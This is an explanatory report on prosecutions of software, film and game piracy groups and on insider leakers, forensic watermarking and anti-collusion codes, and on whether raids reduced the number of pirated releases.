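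The first three defendants from Higher Education pleaded guilty to conspiracy in March 2005. Seth Kleinberg had supplied games to Fairlight and Kalisto, helped crack them, and moved them between servers. Another man had cut games down to fit on a single CD, and a third had built two large servers for the groups. Kleinberg faced up to ten years in prison and the others up to five.

By then a court in Singapore had sentenced a target of Operation Higher Education to 15 months in prison. He had paid members of Fairlight for access to new games, which he used as masters to make discs for sale. So some members of a leading group took money despite the Scene's rules against it, although this doesn't show that most did.

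Fastlink had produced six American convictions by March 2005 and 12 by that July. The 60th came in 2009, when the games cracker Bryan Thomas Black pleaded guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *60th Felony Conviction Obtained in Software Piracy Crackdown "Operation Fastlink"* gives a total of more than 120 search warrants in 12 countries. It also credits the operation with removing more than $50 million worth of works from illicit distribution, which can only mean the copies on the computers that police seized.

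The department didn't list the sentences in the earlier cases when it announced the 60th conviction. Black faced a maximum of five years, but the Buccaneer cases show that actual sentences can be far below the maximum. Sixty convictions are evidence that investigators could identify people and prove cases against them, but much weaker evidence of how severely the courts punished the Scene.

Operation Site Down followed in June 2005. Together, Fastlink and Site Down involved more than 200 search warrants in 15 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Eight Charged in Internet Piracy Crackdown* (2005). Subtracting the Fastlink total leaves roughly 80 warrants for Site Down. One undercover FBI investigation, run from Charlotte, North Carolina, supplied targets for both operations. If its agents were still inside the Scene after the 2004 raids, the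 groups that survived Fastlink had failed to find them.

In July 2005 prosecutors in Charlotte charged eight people with criminal copyright infringement or conspiracy to commit it. Prosecutors described them as leaders, crackers, suppliers, and people who hosted or administered servers. A grand jury indicted four of them. The other four were charged by "information", which prosecutors file without a grand jury, usually after the defendant has agreed to plead guilty.

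Site Down also included Operation Copycat, an undercover FBI investigation based in San Jose, California. Four people faced felony copyright charges there in July 2005. Both Fastlink and Site Down depended on agents who spent months or years winning the groups' trust before any arrests. Undercover work takes far more time than tracing an internet address, but it gives prosecutors evidence of each member's role in a group.

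### The SPARKS case

The SPARKS group relied on physical discs to pirate films and television programmes. Its members allegedly lied to wholesale distributors in New York and New Jersey about why they needed DVDs and Blu-ray discs before the release date. They collected the discs or had them posted to other members, who removed the copy protection and uploaded the contents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting U.S. Attorney Announces Federal Charges And International Operation* (2020) alleged that between 2011 and 2020 the group had released nearly every film from the major studios.

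The department hasn't explained how investigators found the members. The discs may have helped, because SPARKS dealt with companies and sent packages between physical addresses, while a group that takes its programs from a hacked server leaves only digital traces. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service investigated the case jointly with Homeland Security Investigations, the agency that now does the work Customs agents did in Buccaneer. The group also uploaded photographs of the discs in their packaging to prove that its copies were genuine, which gave investigators evidence of where the discs came from.

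In August 2020 police arrested George Bridi, a British national, in Cyprus and Jonatan Correa in Kansas. A third defendant, Umar Ahmad of Norway, escaped arrest. With help from authorities in 18 other countries, investigators took dozens of servers offline. According to TorrentFreak's *Alleged SPARKS Member 'Raid' Pleads Not Guilty to Piracy Charges*, topsites had begun to shut down on 25 August, hours before the US Justice Department announced the case.

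Prosecutors charged all three with conspiracy to infringe copyright. They also charged Bridi with conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiracy to transport stolen property. A wire fraud charge had failed against LaMacchia, who had only helped people copy works. It was probably available against Bridi because his group had allegedly tricked distributors into handing over discs, which are ordinary property. Bridi pleaded guilty only to the copyright conspiracy.

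Judge Richard Berman sentenced both men. In May 2021, he gave Correa time served and 27 months of supervised release, the first three in a community facility so that Correa could keep running his business, according to TorrentFreak's *Member of Busted Scene Piracy Group SPARKS Avoids Prison Sentence*. Correa also had to pay $54,000 to the Motion Picture Association. The guidelines allowed up to 18 months in prison, but prosecutors asked for leniency because his role was small and he hadn't joined for money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Extradition Of British National* (2021) gives the term of supervised release as three years and three months. This looks like an error, since the Reuters report on Bridi's sentence also gives 27 months.

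Cyprus extradited Bridi in August 2021, about a year after his arrest. In February 2022 he was sentenced to 22 months in prison and ordered to pay $120,000 (Stempel, 2022, *British man gets 22 months in prison over global movie piracy*, Reuters). Prosecutors had asked for 27 to 33 months, partly to deter other pirates, according to TorrentFreak. Bridi had already spent 17½ months in custody, so he had at most four and a half months left to serve. Ahmad was still at large.

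Bridi told the court that his group had wanted to beat other groups, not make money, TorrentFreak reported. But the judge treated him more harshly than Correa, apparently because of his "important supervisory role". Leaders and major suppliers also received the longest terms in Buccaneer. Bridi's 22 months was still less than half of what Sankus had received 20 years earlier, although the losses alleged against Bridi's group were several times those in the DrinkOrDie pleas.

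The payments were also less than 1% of the alleged damage. Prosecutors claimed that SPARKS had cost the studios tens of millions of dollars, and the two men together had to pay $174,000. Correa's share was the amount the government linked to his own role. Because both men pleaded guilty, prosecutors didn't have to prove the larger figure in these cases.

American courts no longer seem unusually severe towards people who copy without profit. In March 2025, *SuperBits and DanishBytes Torrent Uploader and 'The Scene'-Linked Man Sentenced to Prison* (Apostol, 2025) reported two Danish sentences that included prison time. One was for a man with links to the Scene. The other man had uploaded works to two file-sharing sites and was sentenced to nine months, of which he had to serve three. One of the two cases involved neither a profit motive nor a criminal record.

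### A first uploader in Japan

On 28 July 2026, police in Kyoto arrested a 56-year-old man on suspicion of being the first to upload *Midnight Taxi*, a drama from the Japanese broadcaster NHK, to the site Nyaa. The arrest became widely known in August because of how investigators had found him. *Copyright Infringement First Uploader (Seeder)* (2026), from the Japanese anti-piracy trade body CODA, calls it a landmark case.

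Nyaa is a torrent site. It lists small files that tell a user's software where to find a programme's data, and users download pieces of the programme from one another rather than from Nyaa. The users sharing a programme at any moment are its swarm. At the beginning only the first uploader has a complete copy, and everyone else's copy comes from his. For nearly two decades, copyright owners have caught file-sharers by joining swarms and recording the other users' internet addresses.

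CODA says it used a different method this time, a tool from the Japan Hacker Association that analyses how data moves through torrent sites, such as the index sites that list files and the trackers that connect users. CODA told TorrentFreak for *Japanese Police Arrest NYAA ‘First Uploader,’ But Not by Watching the Swarm* that the tool doesn't analyse the swarm, the group of users sharing a file. CODA passed its information to the police, who then identified the man through their own investigation.

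It isn't clear how the tool could identify an uploader, because, as TorrentFreak pointed out, data from index sites and trackers doesn't normally lead to a particular broadband customer. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese authorities use new tool to identify initial torrent uploaders* suggested that CODA had watched the trackers over a long period to see which internet address was repeatedly the first to offer a complete copy. It also guessed that the man had logged in to Nyaa without hiding his address. CODA refused to disclose the technique because that could harm later investigations, so outsiders can't check either theory. Ordinary police work may have mattered more than the tool, since the investigation reportedly began around April 2024, more than two years before the arrest.

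The law firm Rouse, in *Japan Arrests A Nyaa "First Seeder"*, reads the case as a move from blocking sites to pursuing the sources. The man was a source in that his copy came first. Police allege that he uploaded about a thousand NHK recordings over five years, and he reportedly admitted the offence and said he wanted people around the world to see NHK's work. But he had not cracked any protection that few others could break, and many other viewers could have recorded the same broadcasts. Kyoto police had already taken action in 2025 against three people who only passed on files from Nyaa, so they were also pursuing people who were not first uploaders.

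The technique would probably be less useful against a release group, because CODA's tool analyzes public torrent sites, while release groups publish on topsites. When a release appears on Nyaa, the first uploader there may have no contact with the group that made it.

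## How are insiders who leak software traced, charged and punished?

A release group can only crack software that someone has supplied. Unreleased software comes from employees and contractors with lawful access, people who trick a company into handing over an early copy, or hackers who break in. Investigators look for different evidence in each case. A company can list the employees who had a file, and a person who tricked the company usually leaves orders and delivery addresses, but a hacker may leave only a record of an innocent employee's login.

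### How many leaks come from insiders?

In *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (2003), Byers, Cranor and colleagues tried to count insider leaks of films. They searched file-sharing networks for 312 popular films and found 285 copies, covering 183 of the films. They then looked for signs of each copy's source, such as its quality, the date it first appeared, and any on-screen text marking it as a studio's property. They concluded that industry insiders had probably leaked 77% of the copies.

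Of the films already on sale as DVDs, only 5% had first appeared online after the DVD came out, so people who bought a disc and copied it were rarely the first source.

The study counted critics, awards judges, cinema projectionists and workers at disc factories as insiders, so the 77% is not an estimate of leaks by studio employees. The method also couldn't distinguish an insider from an outsider who had lied to a distributor to get a disc early, because both would produce the same high-quality copy before the release date. The figure is also old, and streaming now lets any subscriber copy a film on the day it appears. This probably makes insiders less important for released films, though not for unreleased ones. There doesn't seem to be a similar count for software.

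### Employees who helped Pirates with Attitudes

In May 2000 a federal grand jury in Chicago indicted 17 people over the release group Pirates with Attitudes. Five of them worked for Intel and one for Microsoft.

The Intel employees supplied hardware rather than Intel's software. The group kept its main server, Sentinel, at a Canadian university without the university managers' knowledge, and by December 1998 it was running out of storage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, four of the employees arranged to send it Intel equipment at the company's expense, in return for access to the pirated programs for themselves and their colleagues. The fifth set up servers inside Intel so that other staff could use the programs too.

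Justin Robbins, the Microsoft employee, was closer to a typical supplier. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that he gave the group Microsoft programs and let its leader, Robin Rothberg, use Robbins's name and password to enter Microsoft's internal network. Sharing the password may have been the more serious breach, since it let Rothberg look for programs himself while Microsoft's records showed the user as Robbins.

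The FBI seems to have found these employees through the group, not through their employers. A confidential informant gave agents access to Sentinel, where they saw an index of thousands of pirated titles. The agents traced the server to the university, and the people who ran it there agreed to cooperate.

Prosecutors charged all 17 defendants with one count of conspiracy to infringe copyright, a charge that also covers someone who only ships a hard drive. The Intel employees pleaded guilty (U.S. Department of Justice, *Software Pirate Guilty of Copyright Infringement Under NET Act*), and Robbins did so later. In April 2002 a judge sentenced 11 defendants. These must have included all five Intel employees, because the department accounts for everyone else by name. Many of the 11 had cooperated and received three to six months in a community facility or at home, with probation. The only prison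 term the department mentions among the 11 went to a member of the group, so the Intel employees probably avoided prison. Robbins was still awaiting his sentence.

Users had downloaded more than 4,300 gigabytes from Sentinel before police shut it down in January 2000. Agents investigating smaller sites had earlier found many files with notes showing that they came from Pirates with Attitudes. The prosecution therefore ended the group's supply but did not remove the copies already in circulation.

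A supplier doesn't always have an insider's job. Greg Hurley, a supplier to Fairlight, was stuck at home with an injury when he became involved in 2002, according to BetaNews' *Final plea entered in long-running warez case*. He admitted having access to servers that stored pirated titles and conspiring with people who uploaded them, so he may have passed on works that others had obtained. His plea carried up to 27 months in prison, but BetaNews didn't expect him to serve any time.

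### How Microsoft found Alex Kibkalo

In July and August 2012, Alex Kibkalo, a Microsoft software architect in Lebanon, copied unreleased Windows 8 fixes and an internal software kit to his personal cloud storage and sent the links to a blogger in France. The kit helped explain how Microsoft's servers check product keys. *Ex-Microsoft worker accused of trade-secret leaks* (2014) describes an FBI complaint alleging that he encouraged the blogger to share the kit with people who could write a fake activation server. Such a server could have activated unpaid copies of Windows, so the kit was potentially worth more to pirates than one early copy of Windows.

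The blogger hid his identity, but he used Hotmail, which Microsoft owned. Microsoft received a tip that he had the kit, confirmed that the code was genuine, and on 7 September 2012 approved a search of his account. The search found messages from Kibkalo. Microsoft also read the two men's instant messages and checked Kibkalo's cloud storage, according to *Microsoft says it snooped on Hotmail to track leak* (Nakashima, 2014). Kibkalo admitted the leak to company investigators later that month.

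The FBI arrested him in March 2014, about 19 months after the leak. He pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets at the end of the month and agreed to pay Microsoft $22,500, the Associated Press (2014) reported. In June a judge sentenced him to three months in prison, most of which he had already served, and waived a fine because he couldn't afford one. The judgment didn't include the $22,500 payment, according to The Register's *Windows 8 leaker gets three months, booted back to Russia* (2014), and the authorities planned to deport him to Russia.

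It isn't clear how far the kit spread. The Windows 8 fixes would have lost most of their value as secrets when Microsoft released them, long before the arrest.

### Should Microsoft have read the blogger's email?

Microsoft had no warrant for the search. It cited Hotmail's terms of service, which allowed it to read users' messages to protect its own property. Its deputy general counsel, John Frank, said courts don't issue orders for someone to search themselves. He promised that before any future search, a separate legal team and a former federal judge would have to agree that the evidence could justify a court order.

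The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called this a "corporate shadow court" (EFF, 2014). It argued that Microsoft was searching a customer's messages, not searching itself, and that if the company had enough evidence for a warrant, it could have taken the tip to the FBI and let a real judge decide. The foundation also warned that Microsoft's terms allowed searches for far less serious reasons, such as a link to a website containing nudity.

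The foundation had the better argument. Microsoft had confirmed that the blogger's code was genuine, so the FBI would have had a good case for a warrant. Going to the FBI first might have slowed the search, but after finding Kibkalo, Microsoft waited ten months, until July 2013, to give agents its results. About a week after the search became public, Microsoft ended the practice and said it would refer such cases to law enforcement.

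The method was also unusually convenient, since most companies don't run a suspected leaker's email service and have to rely on their own records or ask the police for help.

### Why trade-secret law suits leaks

Prosecutors charged Kibkalo under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which they have also used for thefts at AI companies. The act makes stealing a trade secret a federal crime, and ordinary commercial theft carries up to ten years in prison. Information counts as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because other people don't know it.

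For the ordinary offence, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant:

- knowingly took, copied or passed on the secret without permission
- meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically
- intended to harm the owner, or knew that the act would.

The trade secret must also relate to a product or service used in, or intended for use in, interstate or foreign commerce. Commercial software rarely fails this requirement.

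Copyright law is poorly suited to Kibkalo's leak. The No Electronic Theft Act relies on retail value, but an internal software kit has no retail price. The 2005 law on unreleased works doesn't require a retail value, but it covers only works put on a network open to the public, and Kibkalo sent private links to one person. Copyright also protects how code is written but not the methods it reveals, so a programmer could study Microsoft's activation kit and write a fake server without copying any of its code.

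Prosecutors can also use trade-secret law before anything has spread. In FindLaw's *US v. Lange* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had only tried to sell computer data containing trade secrets. The same court went further in 2013, in the case of former Motorola engineer Hanjuan Jin. According to Crowell & Moring's *Circuit Court Opinion Confirms Broad Scope of Federal Criminal Trade Secrets Statute* (2013), the court held that prosecutors needn't prove that a defendant planned to pass the material on or that its value could be expressed in money.

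Trade secret law is less useful when the leak is a finished program about to go on sale, because any customer will soon be able to buy and examine it, even if its source code stays secret for decades. Copyright infringement is usually the simpler charge in such cases.

Publication can also end trade-secret protection, although not always immediately. In 2004 prosecutors charged William Genovese with trade-secret theft for selling part of the Windows source code, which someone else had already leaked. He argued that he couldn't have known that code found on the internet was still a secret. The judge disagreed, because an illegal release doesn't end protection until the information becomes generally known. Genovese received two years in prison, eight times Kibkalo's sentence, although he was further from the original leak. His case suggests that prosecutors can charge early resellers as well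 as the original leaker, but it gets harder to argue that the code is still secret as more people obtain it.

### People who lie or break in

The kind of deceit the SPARKS group used on wholesalers is usually easier to trace than hacking. But two of the best-known video game hackers were easy to identify, for reasons that won't apply to most other hackers.

**Half-Life 2.** In 2003 Axel Gembe, a German hacker, broke into the game developer Valve's network. The source code of *Half-Life 2* appeared online that autumn, about a year before the game came out. According to GamesRadar's *Half-Life 2 hacker still remorseful over role in 2003 leak*, a friend of Gembe's put the code on torrent sites. In February 2004 Gembe emailed Valve's head, Gabe Newell, to apologise. Valve offered him a fake job interview, and he confessed to the break-in.

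The FBI planned to arrest Gembe when he landed in the United States, but German police arrested him first and charged him with hacking into Valve's network. Nobody proved that he had uploaded the code, and he received two years' probation, Kotaku Australia reports. The sentence was therefore for the break-in, and no court decided who first released the code. The sentence did not remove the leaked version, which contains levels and enemies that the finished game doesn't, and fans were still playing and rebuilding it years later.

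**Grand Theft Auto VI.** Arion Kurtaj, a teenage member of Lapsus$, broke into Rockstar Games in September 2022. Lapsus$ stole companies' data and demanded money to keep it private. Police had already arrested Kurtaj in January and March of that year, according to TechRadar's *Teenager involved with hack which led to GTA 6 leak, court finds*. At the time of the break-in, he was on bail without his computer, living in a hotel for protection from rival hackers.

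He got around this with a phone, a keyboard and mouse, and an Amazon Fire Stick that he plugged into the hotel television. He took 90 videos of the unfinished game, threatened to release its source code, and announced himself to Rockstar's staff in their chat system. Engadget's *GTA 6 hacker pleads guilty to stealing and leaking gameplay footage* reports that he posted the footage and some source code after the blackmail failed. Police searched his room and, in the prosecutors' words, caught him "red handed". They knew his name and where he was staying, so the case is weak evidence of how well police can trace an unknown hacker.

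The courts took four years to resolve the case against the Grand Theft Auto 6 hacker. Psychiatrists found him unfit for trial because of his severe autism, so in 2023 a jury decided only whether he had committed the acts. The Independent's *Teen who leaked Grand Theft Auto 6 footage blackmailed developer Rockstar* reports that the jury found he had committed 12 offences, including three of blackmail. A judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely. Help Net Security's *GTA 6 hacker sentenced to seven years and released the same day* (2026) reports that a court ruled in January 2026 that the hospital order could end, which allowed the original charges to go to trial.

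On 16 November 2026 Kurtaj pleaded guilty to six offences, none of them blackmail: four under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, one of fraud and one of having a mobile phone in prison, according to Martin (2026), in *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hacker sentenced to seven years*. Prosecutors left seven other charges "on file", so they can't pursue them unless a court agrees. A week later the judge set a nine-year sentence and took off two years for the time he had spent in hospital. He had already been in custody so long that he was released on licence the same day. The sentence also covered attacks on Uber, the digital bank Revolut and the telecoms company BT/EE, so it doesn't show what he would have received for the game leak alone.

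The judge put Rockstar's cost of dealing with the hack at $1.5 million, excluding wider commercial effects, according to The Straits Times' *British hacker who leaked Grand Theft Auto VI footage gets 7 years’*. Rockstar had claimed $5 million. Watching clips of an unfinished game is no substitute for playing it, so Grand Theft Auto VI's $3.79 billion in retail sales on its first day in November 2026 doesn't show that leaks are harmless.

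Arresting Kurtaj couldn't undo the leak, because other people had already copied the footage. It didn't prevent new leaks either. Rockstar tightened security and banned developers from working at home, but another leaker began releasing videos of the game in the summer of 2026, while Kurtaj was in custody. Kurtaj had already been arrested twice in nine months when he attacked Rockstar, so the threat of prosecution clearly didn't deter him, though a severely autistic teenager is hardly a typical offender.

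### An arrest two months after the leak

Police in India responded much faster to the leak of *Jana Nayagan*, a Tamil film starring the actor and politician Vijay. Clips appeared online on 9 April 2026, followed by high-definition copies. The film was still unreleased because India's certification board had not cleared it. Police suspect that a freelance assistant editor copied the raw footage at an editing studio, assembled it into a complete film and shared it with associates, according to LatestLY's *'Jana Nayagan' Piracy Case* (2026).

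Police registered the case on 11 April and arrested six people the next day for allegedly passing the film on. They also arrested a cable operator in Coimbatore who had allegedly shown it on a local television channel. The main suspect evaded arrest until 10 June, 62 days after the leak. His arrest and another man's brought the total to 19, The News Minute (2026) reported. It isn't clear whether the main suspect is the freelance editor that LatestLY describes. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

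The film still had no release date during those two months, so the pirated copies had no legal competition. Even an arrest within a day or two would probably have come too late, because a film starring someone as popular as Vijay could easily spread as fast as the leaked *Star Wars* prequel did. If the suspect is guilty, the later arrest may stop him from leaking another film, but it can't protect this one.

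### How a forensic watermark identifies a copy

Owners can shorten the search for a leaker by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. A forensic watermark is a hidden mark that shows whose copy leaked. For a film that a studio sends to 1,000 reviewers, a simple version works like this:

1. The studio chooses ten places in the film where viewers won't notice a small change, such as a slight shift in brightness. It makes two versions of each place and labels them 0 and 1.
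2. It gives each reviewer a different sequence of ten digits. Ten places allow 2^10, or 1,024, different sequences.
3. It builds each reviewer's copy from the matching versions and records who received which sequence.
4. If a copy appears online, the studio reads the ten digits from it and looks up the reviewer.

The mark also has to survive compression, cropping and sometimes being filmed off a screen, so real systems repeat the digits many times. A company could also mark software, for instance by varying the order of routines that work equally well in any order, but it has to test these changes more carefully because a mistake may stop the program from running.

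A watermark doesn't seem to have identified the source in any of the cases described above, though watermarks have exposed leakers elsewhere. In 2004 investigators traced pirated films to watermarked copies that studios had sent to Carmine Caridi, an actor who voted in the Academy Awards. He had passed them to an acquaintance, who copied them.

A watermark shows whose copy leaked, but someone else may have leaked it. If a hacker steals a watermarked file from an employee's account, the watermark points to the employee. Robbins's shared password could have caused the same confusion, although in that case the employee was involved. A watermark is therefore a good reason to investigate someone but weak proof of guilt by itself. It also can't help if the leaker takes a copy before the owner marks it. The *Jana Nayagan* editor allegedly worked from raw footage, which a studio may not mark separately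 for each person who handles it.

### What happens when recipients combine their copies

Two reviewers can defeat the simple scheme by comparing copies. In a short example, one copy has the sequence 0011 and the other has 0101. The copies differ in the second and third places, which shows the reviewers where those marks are. They can choose either version of each mark and produce 0111, which may belong to an innocent third reviewer. They could also blend the two versions until the digits are hard to read.

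They can't easily do this in the first and fourth places, where their copies are identical and nothing shows that a mark exists. Most anti-collusion codes rely on this limit. They use so many places that any group of colluders will share enough digits to identify at least one of them.

Gábor Tardos published an especially efficient code of this kind in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003). For each place in the film, the owner secretly picks a probability p, usually near 0 or 1. Each recipient gets a 1 there with probability p and a 0 otherwise.

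When a copy leaks, the owner gives every recipient a score. Tardos counts only the places where the leaked copy has a 1. If p is the chance that a recipient was given a 1 at that place, a recipient who has a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). When p is 0.1, a match gains three points and a mismatch loses a third of a point. A rare match counts for more because it is less likely to be a coincidence. An innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel out on average, since 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × 1/3. Colluders tend to score much higher, because the leaked copy has to show a 1 wherever they all have one.

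Tardos proved that the following number of places is enough:

m = 100c²k

Here c is the largest number of colluders the owner wants to guard against. To find k, the owner divides the number of recipients by the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent, takes the natural logarithm, and rounds up.

Suppose the studio has 1,000 reviewers, worries about groups of up to five, and accepts a 1% chance of accusing any innocent person. The natural logarithm of 1,000/0.01, or 100,000, is about 11.5, so k is 12. The code needs 100 × 5² × 12, or 30,000 places, compared with ten in the simple scheme.

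The studio accuses anyone who scores above 20ck, which is 1,200 here. An innocent reviewer's score averages zero with a standard deviation of at most 173, so 1,200 is about seven standard deviations away. The five colluders' scores average roughly 1,900, whichever versions they choose where their copies differ. By Tardos's proof, the chance that all five score below the threshold is less than one in a million.

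Extra recipients add little to the length of the code, but extra colluders add a lot. The studio would need 47,500 places if it had a million reviewers instead of 1,000, or 120,000 places if there were ten colluders instead of five.

Thirty thousand places in a two-hour film is about four per second. A system that can hide only one digit every two seconds has room for 3,600, too few for Tardos's formula to guarantee protection against even two colluders among 1,000 reviewers. Later codes are much shorter. Laarhoven and de Weger's *Optimal Symmetric Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2014) shortened the code to about 5% of Tardos's original length for very large groups of colluders, although the saving is smaller for a group of five.

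The proof also assumes that the colluders can't alter a mark where their copies agree. A release group with one unmarked copy can get around this by comparing it with a marked copy to find the marks. So if a studio marks every reviewer's disc but leaves unmarked files on its editors' computers, the marks mainly protect it against leaks by reviewers.

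## Did the raids reduce the supply of pirated releases?

The raids sharply reduced the supply of pirated releases, but not for long. On Wednesday 19 August 2020, Scene groups put out 1,944 new releases, according to TorrentFreak. A week later, the day after the first raids in the SPARKS case, they put out 168, a fall of 91%. Within five months, weekly output was back to about 92% of its earlier level.

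The counts come from Predb.org, a public database that lists Scene releases by name. Groups averaged 1,825 releases a day in the week before the raids, so an unusually busy Wednesday doesn't explain the fall.

TorrentFreak later compared whole weeks. The table leaves out the week of the raids, which included the lowest point. TV-X264, the largest category, covers television programmes in a common video format.

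| Releases per week | Week before the raid week | First week after it | Second week after it | Five months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 12,776 | 3,680 | 4,463 | 11,759 |
| Share of the earlier total | 100% | 29% | 35% | 92% |
| TV-X264 | 5,254 | 572 | – | 4,913 |
| Everything else | 7,522 | 3,108 | – | 6,846 |

TV-X264 releases fell by 89% and all other releases by 59%. By January 2021, TV-X264 releases were back to 94% of their earlier level, and anime, films and pornography had recovered too. TorrentFreak didn't give a separate January figure for games or other software. Game and software releases could have stayed well below normal without much effect on the total, because TV-X264 alone makes up two-fifths of it.

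TorrentFreak says output climbed gradually after September but doesn't give figures for the weeks in between. If it climbed at a steady rate, groups put out roughly 100,000 fewer releases than they would have at their earlier pace, or about eight weeks' worth, not counting the raid week. Many of these releases were probably late rather than lost, since a group that skips a film in September can still release it in November.

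The comparison also has no control. Television schedules differ between August and January, and the pandemic was disrupting film and television production at the time. Both make the 92% figure uncertain, but they can't explain a fall of nine-tenths within a week.

TorrentFreak reported that torrent and streaming sites were also short of new content. This gives some support to the prosecutors' claim that public networks depend on the Scene, at least for new films and television. But TorrentFreak didn't count releases on those sites, so it isn't clear how much of the shortage reached ordinary users.

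### Arrested or just careful?

Prosecutors charged only three people in the SPARKS case, and TorrentFreak linked them to five connected groups that released films and television programmes. But no new games or e-books appeared in the days after the raids. The loss of these five groups can't explain that, so other groups must have stopped by choice or lost the servers they used.

Police raids and voluntary shutdowns probably both took topsites offline. An anonymous notice from inside the Scene said that police had raided more than 29 sites in 14 countries, and many other topsites shut down as a precaution. A group that loses its topsites may have nowhere to release its work, even if police never identify its members.

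Some groups seem to have paused only for days. On the Sunday after the raids, music groups put out more than 800 releases, their highest daily total in two weeks, apparently because they were catching up on work they had held back. But a group called TRUMP went from dozens of television releases a week to none. The database can't show whether its members had been caught by police, were frightened, or later returned under another name.

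Danish police arrested four people in August 2023 and a fifth on 22 November while investigating a network that shared films and television programmes. TorrentFreak's *Several Piracy-Related Arrests Spark Fears of High-Level Crackdown* checked which Danish release groups had gone quiet. It found nothing unusual after the August arrests, but five groups had been silent since about the time of the November arrest, though their silence doesn't prove that the arrest stopped them.

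The timing makes the connection doubtful. One of the five made its last release the day before the arrest, and three others were still releasing the morning after. Groups with no obvious link to Denmark also stopped on 21 November, just before the Thanksgiving holiday in the United States. TorrentFreak heard that some groups had stopped out of caution, but it reported this only about a week after the arrest, too soon to know which groups would return.

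The distinction was clearer in France in 2026. Police arrested several people connected with teams that copied films and series from streaming services, including the former leader of a team called Forward. These teams worked on torrent sites rather than in the Scene. Forward closed for good, while another team, SUPPLY, said it would release less often and hold new titles back for a while to improve its security, according to KultureGeek's *Sites fermés et arrestations*.

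Predb FR, a site that listed new files on private French torrent sites, closed as well. A count based on it would have fallen to zero even if every team had kept releasing files. Part of the drop in 2020 could also be due to missing reports, if channels that supplied Predb.org with names stopped doing so. Missing reports can't explain all of the drop, because people further down the chain noticed the shortage too.

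### The "standstill" of December 2001

There don't seem to be comparable daily counts for Operation Buccaneer, and accounts from that month conflict. For the CNET article *FBI raids cripple software pirates*, Lemos (2001) interviewed members of the Scene in the week after the raids. "Right now, every scene is at a standstill," an anonymous 18-year-old programmer told him. The programmer said groups releasing films on Video CD had stopped, so street sellers in Asia would soon run short of new American films.

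But Chandra found from the groups' own files that groups were releasing again within a week. By 16 December, five days after the main raids and three days before CNET published its article, the group VISPER had released the game *Pocket Tanks Deluxe* with the message "We're Back". Members also kept a running log of the crackdown, which listed groups that were disbanding temporarily and others that would continue with "extreme precautions".

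The programmer was therefore wrong about "every" scene, but one game from one group doesn't show that output was normal. VISPER's message even implies that output had stopped. The most likely explanation is a pause like the one in 2020, with some groups returning within days and others staying away longer, but the size of the pause is unknown.

Members who had escaped the first raid had good reason to stop, because they couldn't know whether a friend was giving their names to Customs. A Customs spokesman told Lemos that nearly everyone the agents questioned was cooperating, and that the agents had used what they learned to carry out almost a dozen extra searches in a few days.

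Chandra goes further and says that police operations have had no effect on the quantity of pirated releases. He cites a 2014 time-series study by the criminologist David Décary-Hétu but gives none of its figures. The study predates SPARKS, so it can't show what happened in 2020. The two findings may also be compatible. Losing eight weeks' output stands out in a weekly chart, but it is only about 15% of a year's total, and ordinary year-to-year changes could hide much of that.

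### What a release count leaves out

Counting releases gives a useless copy the same weight as a perfect one. In 1992 a cracked version of the design program *3D Studio* spread widely. All its features seemed to work, but it slowly corrupted the 3D models that people built with it. A working crack appeared soon afterwards, so a database would show two releases even though users had gained only one usable program. If raids make groups hurry or lose their best testers, the number of releases could recover before their quality does.

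TorrentFreak's figures also don't include sale dates, so they can't show whether pirated copies now appear later relative to a disc's sale date. Suppose SPARKS used to release a film two weeks before its disc went on sale, and another group now buys the disc on the first day. The database records one release in each case, but the studio has gained two weeks without a high-quality pirated copy. Similarly, the French team SUPPLY, which promised to hold back new titles, might eventually publish as many as before and still do the studios less harm.

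Some groups matter much more than their share of releases suggests. EVO, a group outside the Scene, was notorious for leaking screeners, the advance copies that studios send to critics and awards voters. It stopped at the end of 2022, and TechSpot (2023) reported that Portuguese authorities had arrested its leaders. Far fewer people can get a screener than can copy a streamed television episode, so losing EVO could help studios even if the weekly count didn't noticeably drop.

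Raids also make it harder for the survivors to operate. Chandra found that the Scene came to require encrypted hard drives and tools that hide a user's location, largely in response to arrests. Groups that once printed contact details in their information files now expect newcomers to find them through existing members. After the SPARKS raids, the anonymous notice advised operators to move and rename any site that had hosted the arrested groups, and to keep site business off a chat network that police might have compromised. It also told couriers to avoid careless sites.

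These precautions take time that members could spend on releases, and a group that can't advertise has fewer people to recruit. But they also make the next investigation harder. Whether police gain overall depends on how much output the groups lose compared with how much longer an agent needs to get inside, and release counts can measure only the lost output.

### Did police catch the people who mattered?

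Output might have recovered because police caught people the groups could easily replace. Basamanowicz looked for evidence of this in Operation Copycat, the FBI investigation in California. He took 32 people from the court records and mapped which of seven servers each one used. A computer program then separated a well-connected core from everyone else.

Only three of the 32 went to prison. Up to five others were about as central to the network, but each received three years' probation.

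| Role in the network | Servers used | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Ran two servers and negotiated with release groups | 5 | 15 months |
| Helped run the same two servers and automated them | 3 | 18 months |
| Ran the main server | 2 | 30 months |
| Led a release group | 3 | None |
| Converted films and removed identifying marks | 3 | None |
| Maintained and secured the archive server | 3 | None |
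| Gave money and negotiated with release groups | 3 | None |
| Managed television files on the archive server | 2 | None |

The number is "as many as five" because it depends on the method. Basamanowicz ran the analysis once with extra weight for people who controlled a server and once without it. Removing the extra weight brought the release group's leader into the core and took out the man who managed television files. It also took out the man with the longest sentence, and 15 people who avoided prison had at least as many connections as he did.

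The courts had reasons to treat these people differently. The archive server held less than a third as much as the main one. The alleged release group leader said that other people shared his account and that he had moved files only because the FBI asked him to. The man who received 30 months had also pleaded guilty to distributing tools for breaking copy protection, which raised his sentencing range, and agents had watched him longer than they had watched the others.

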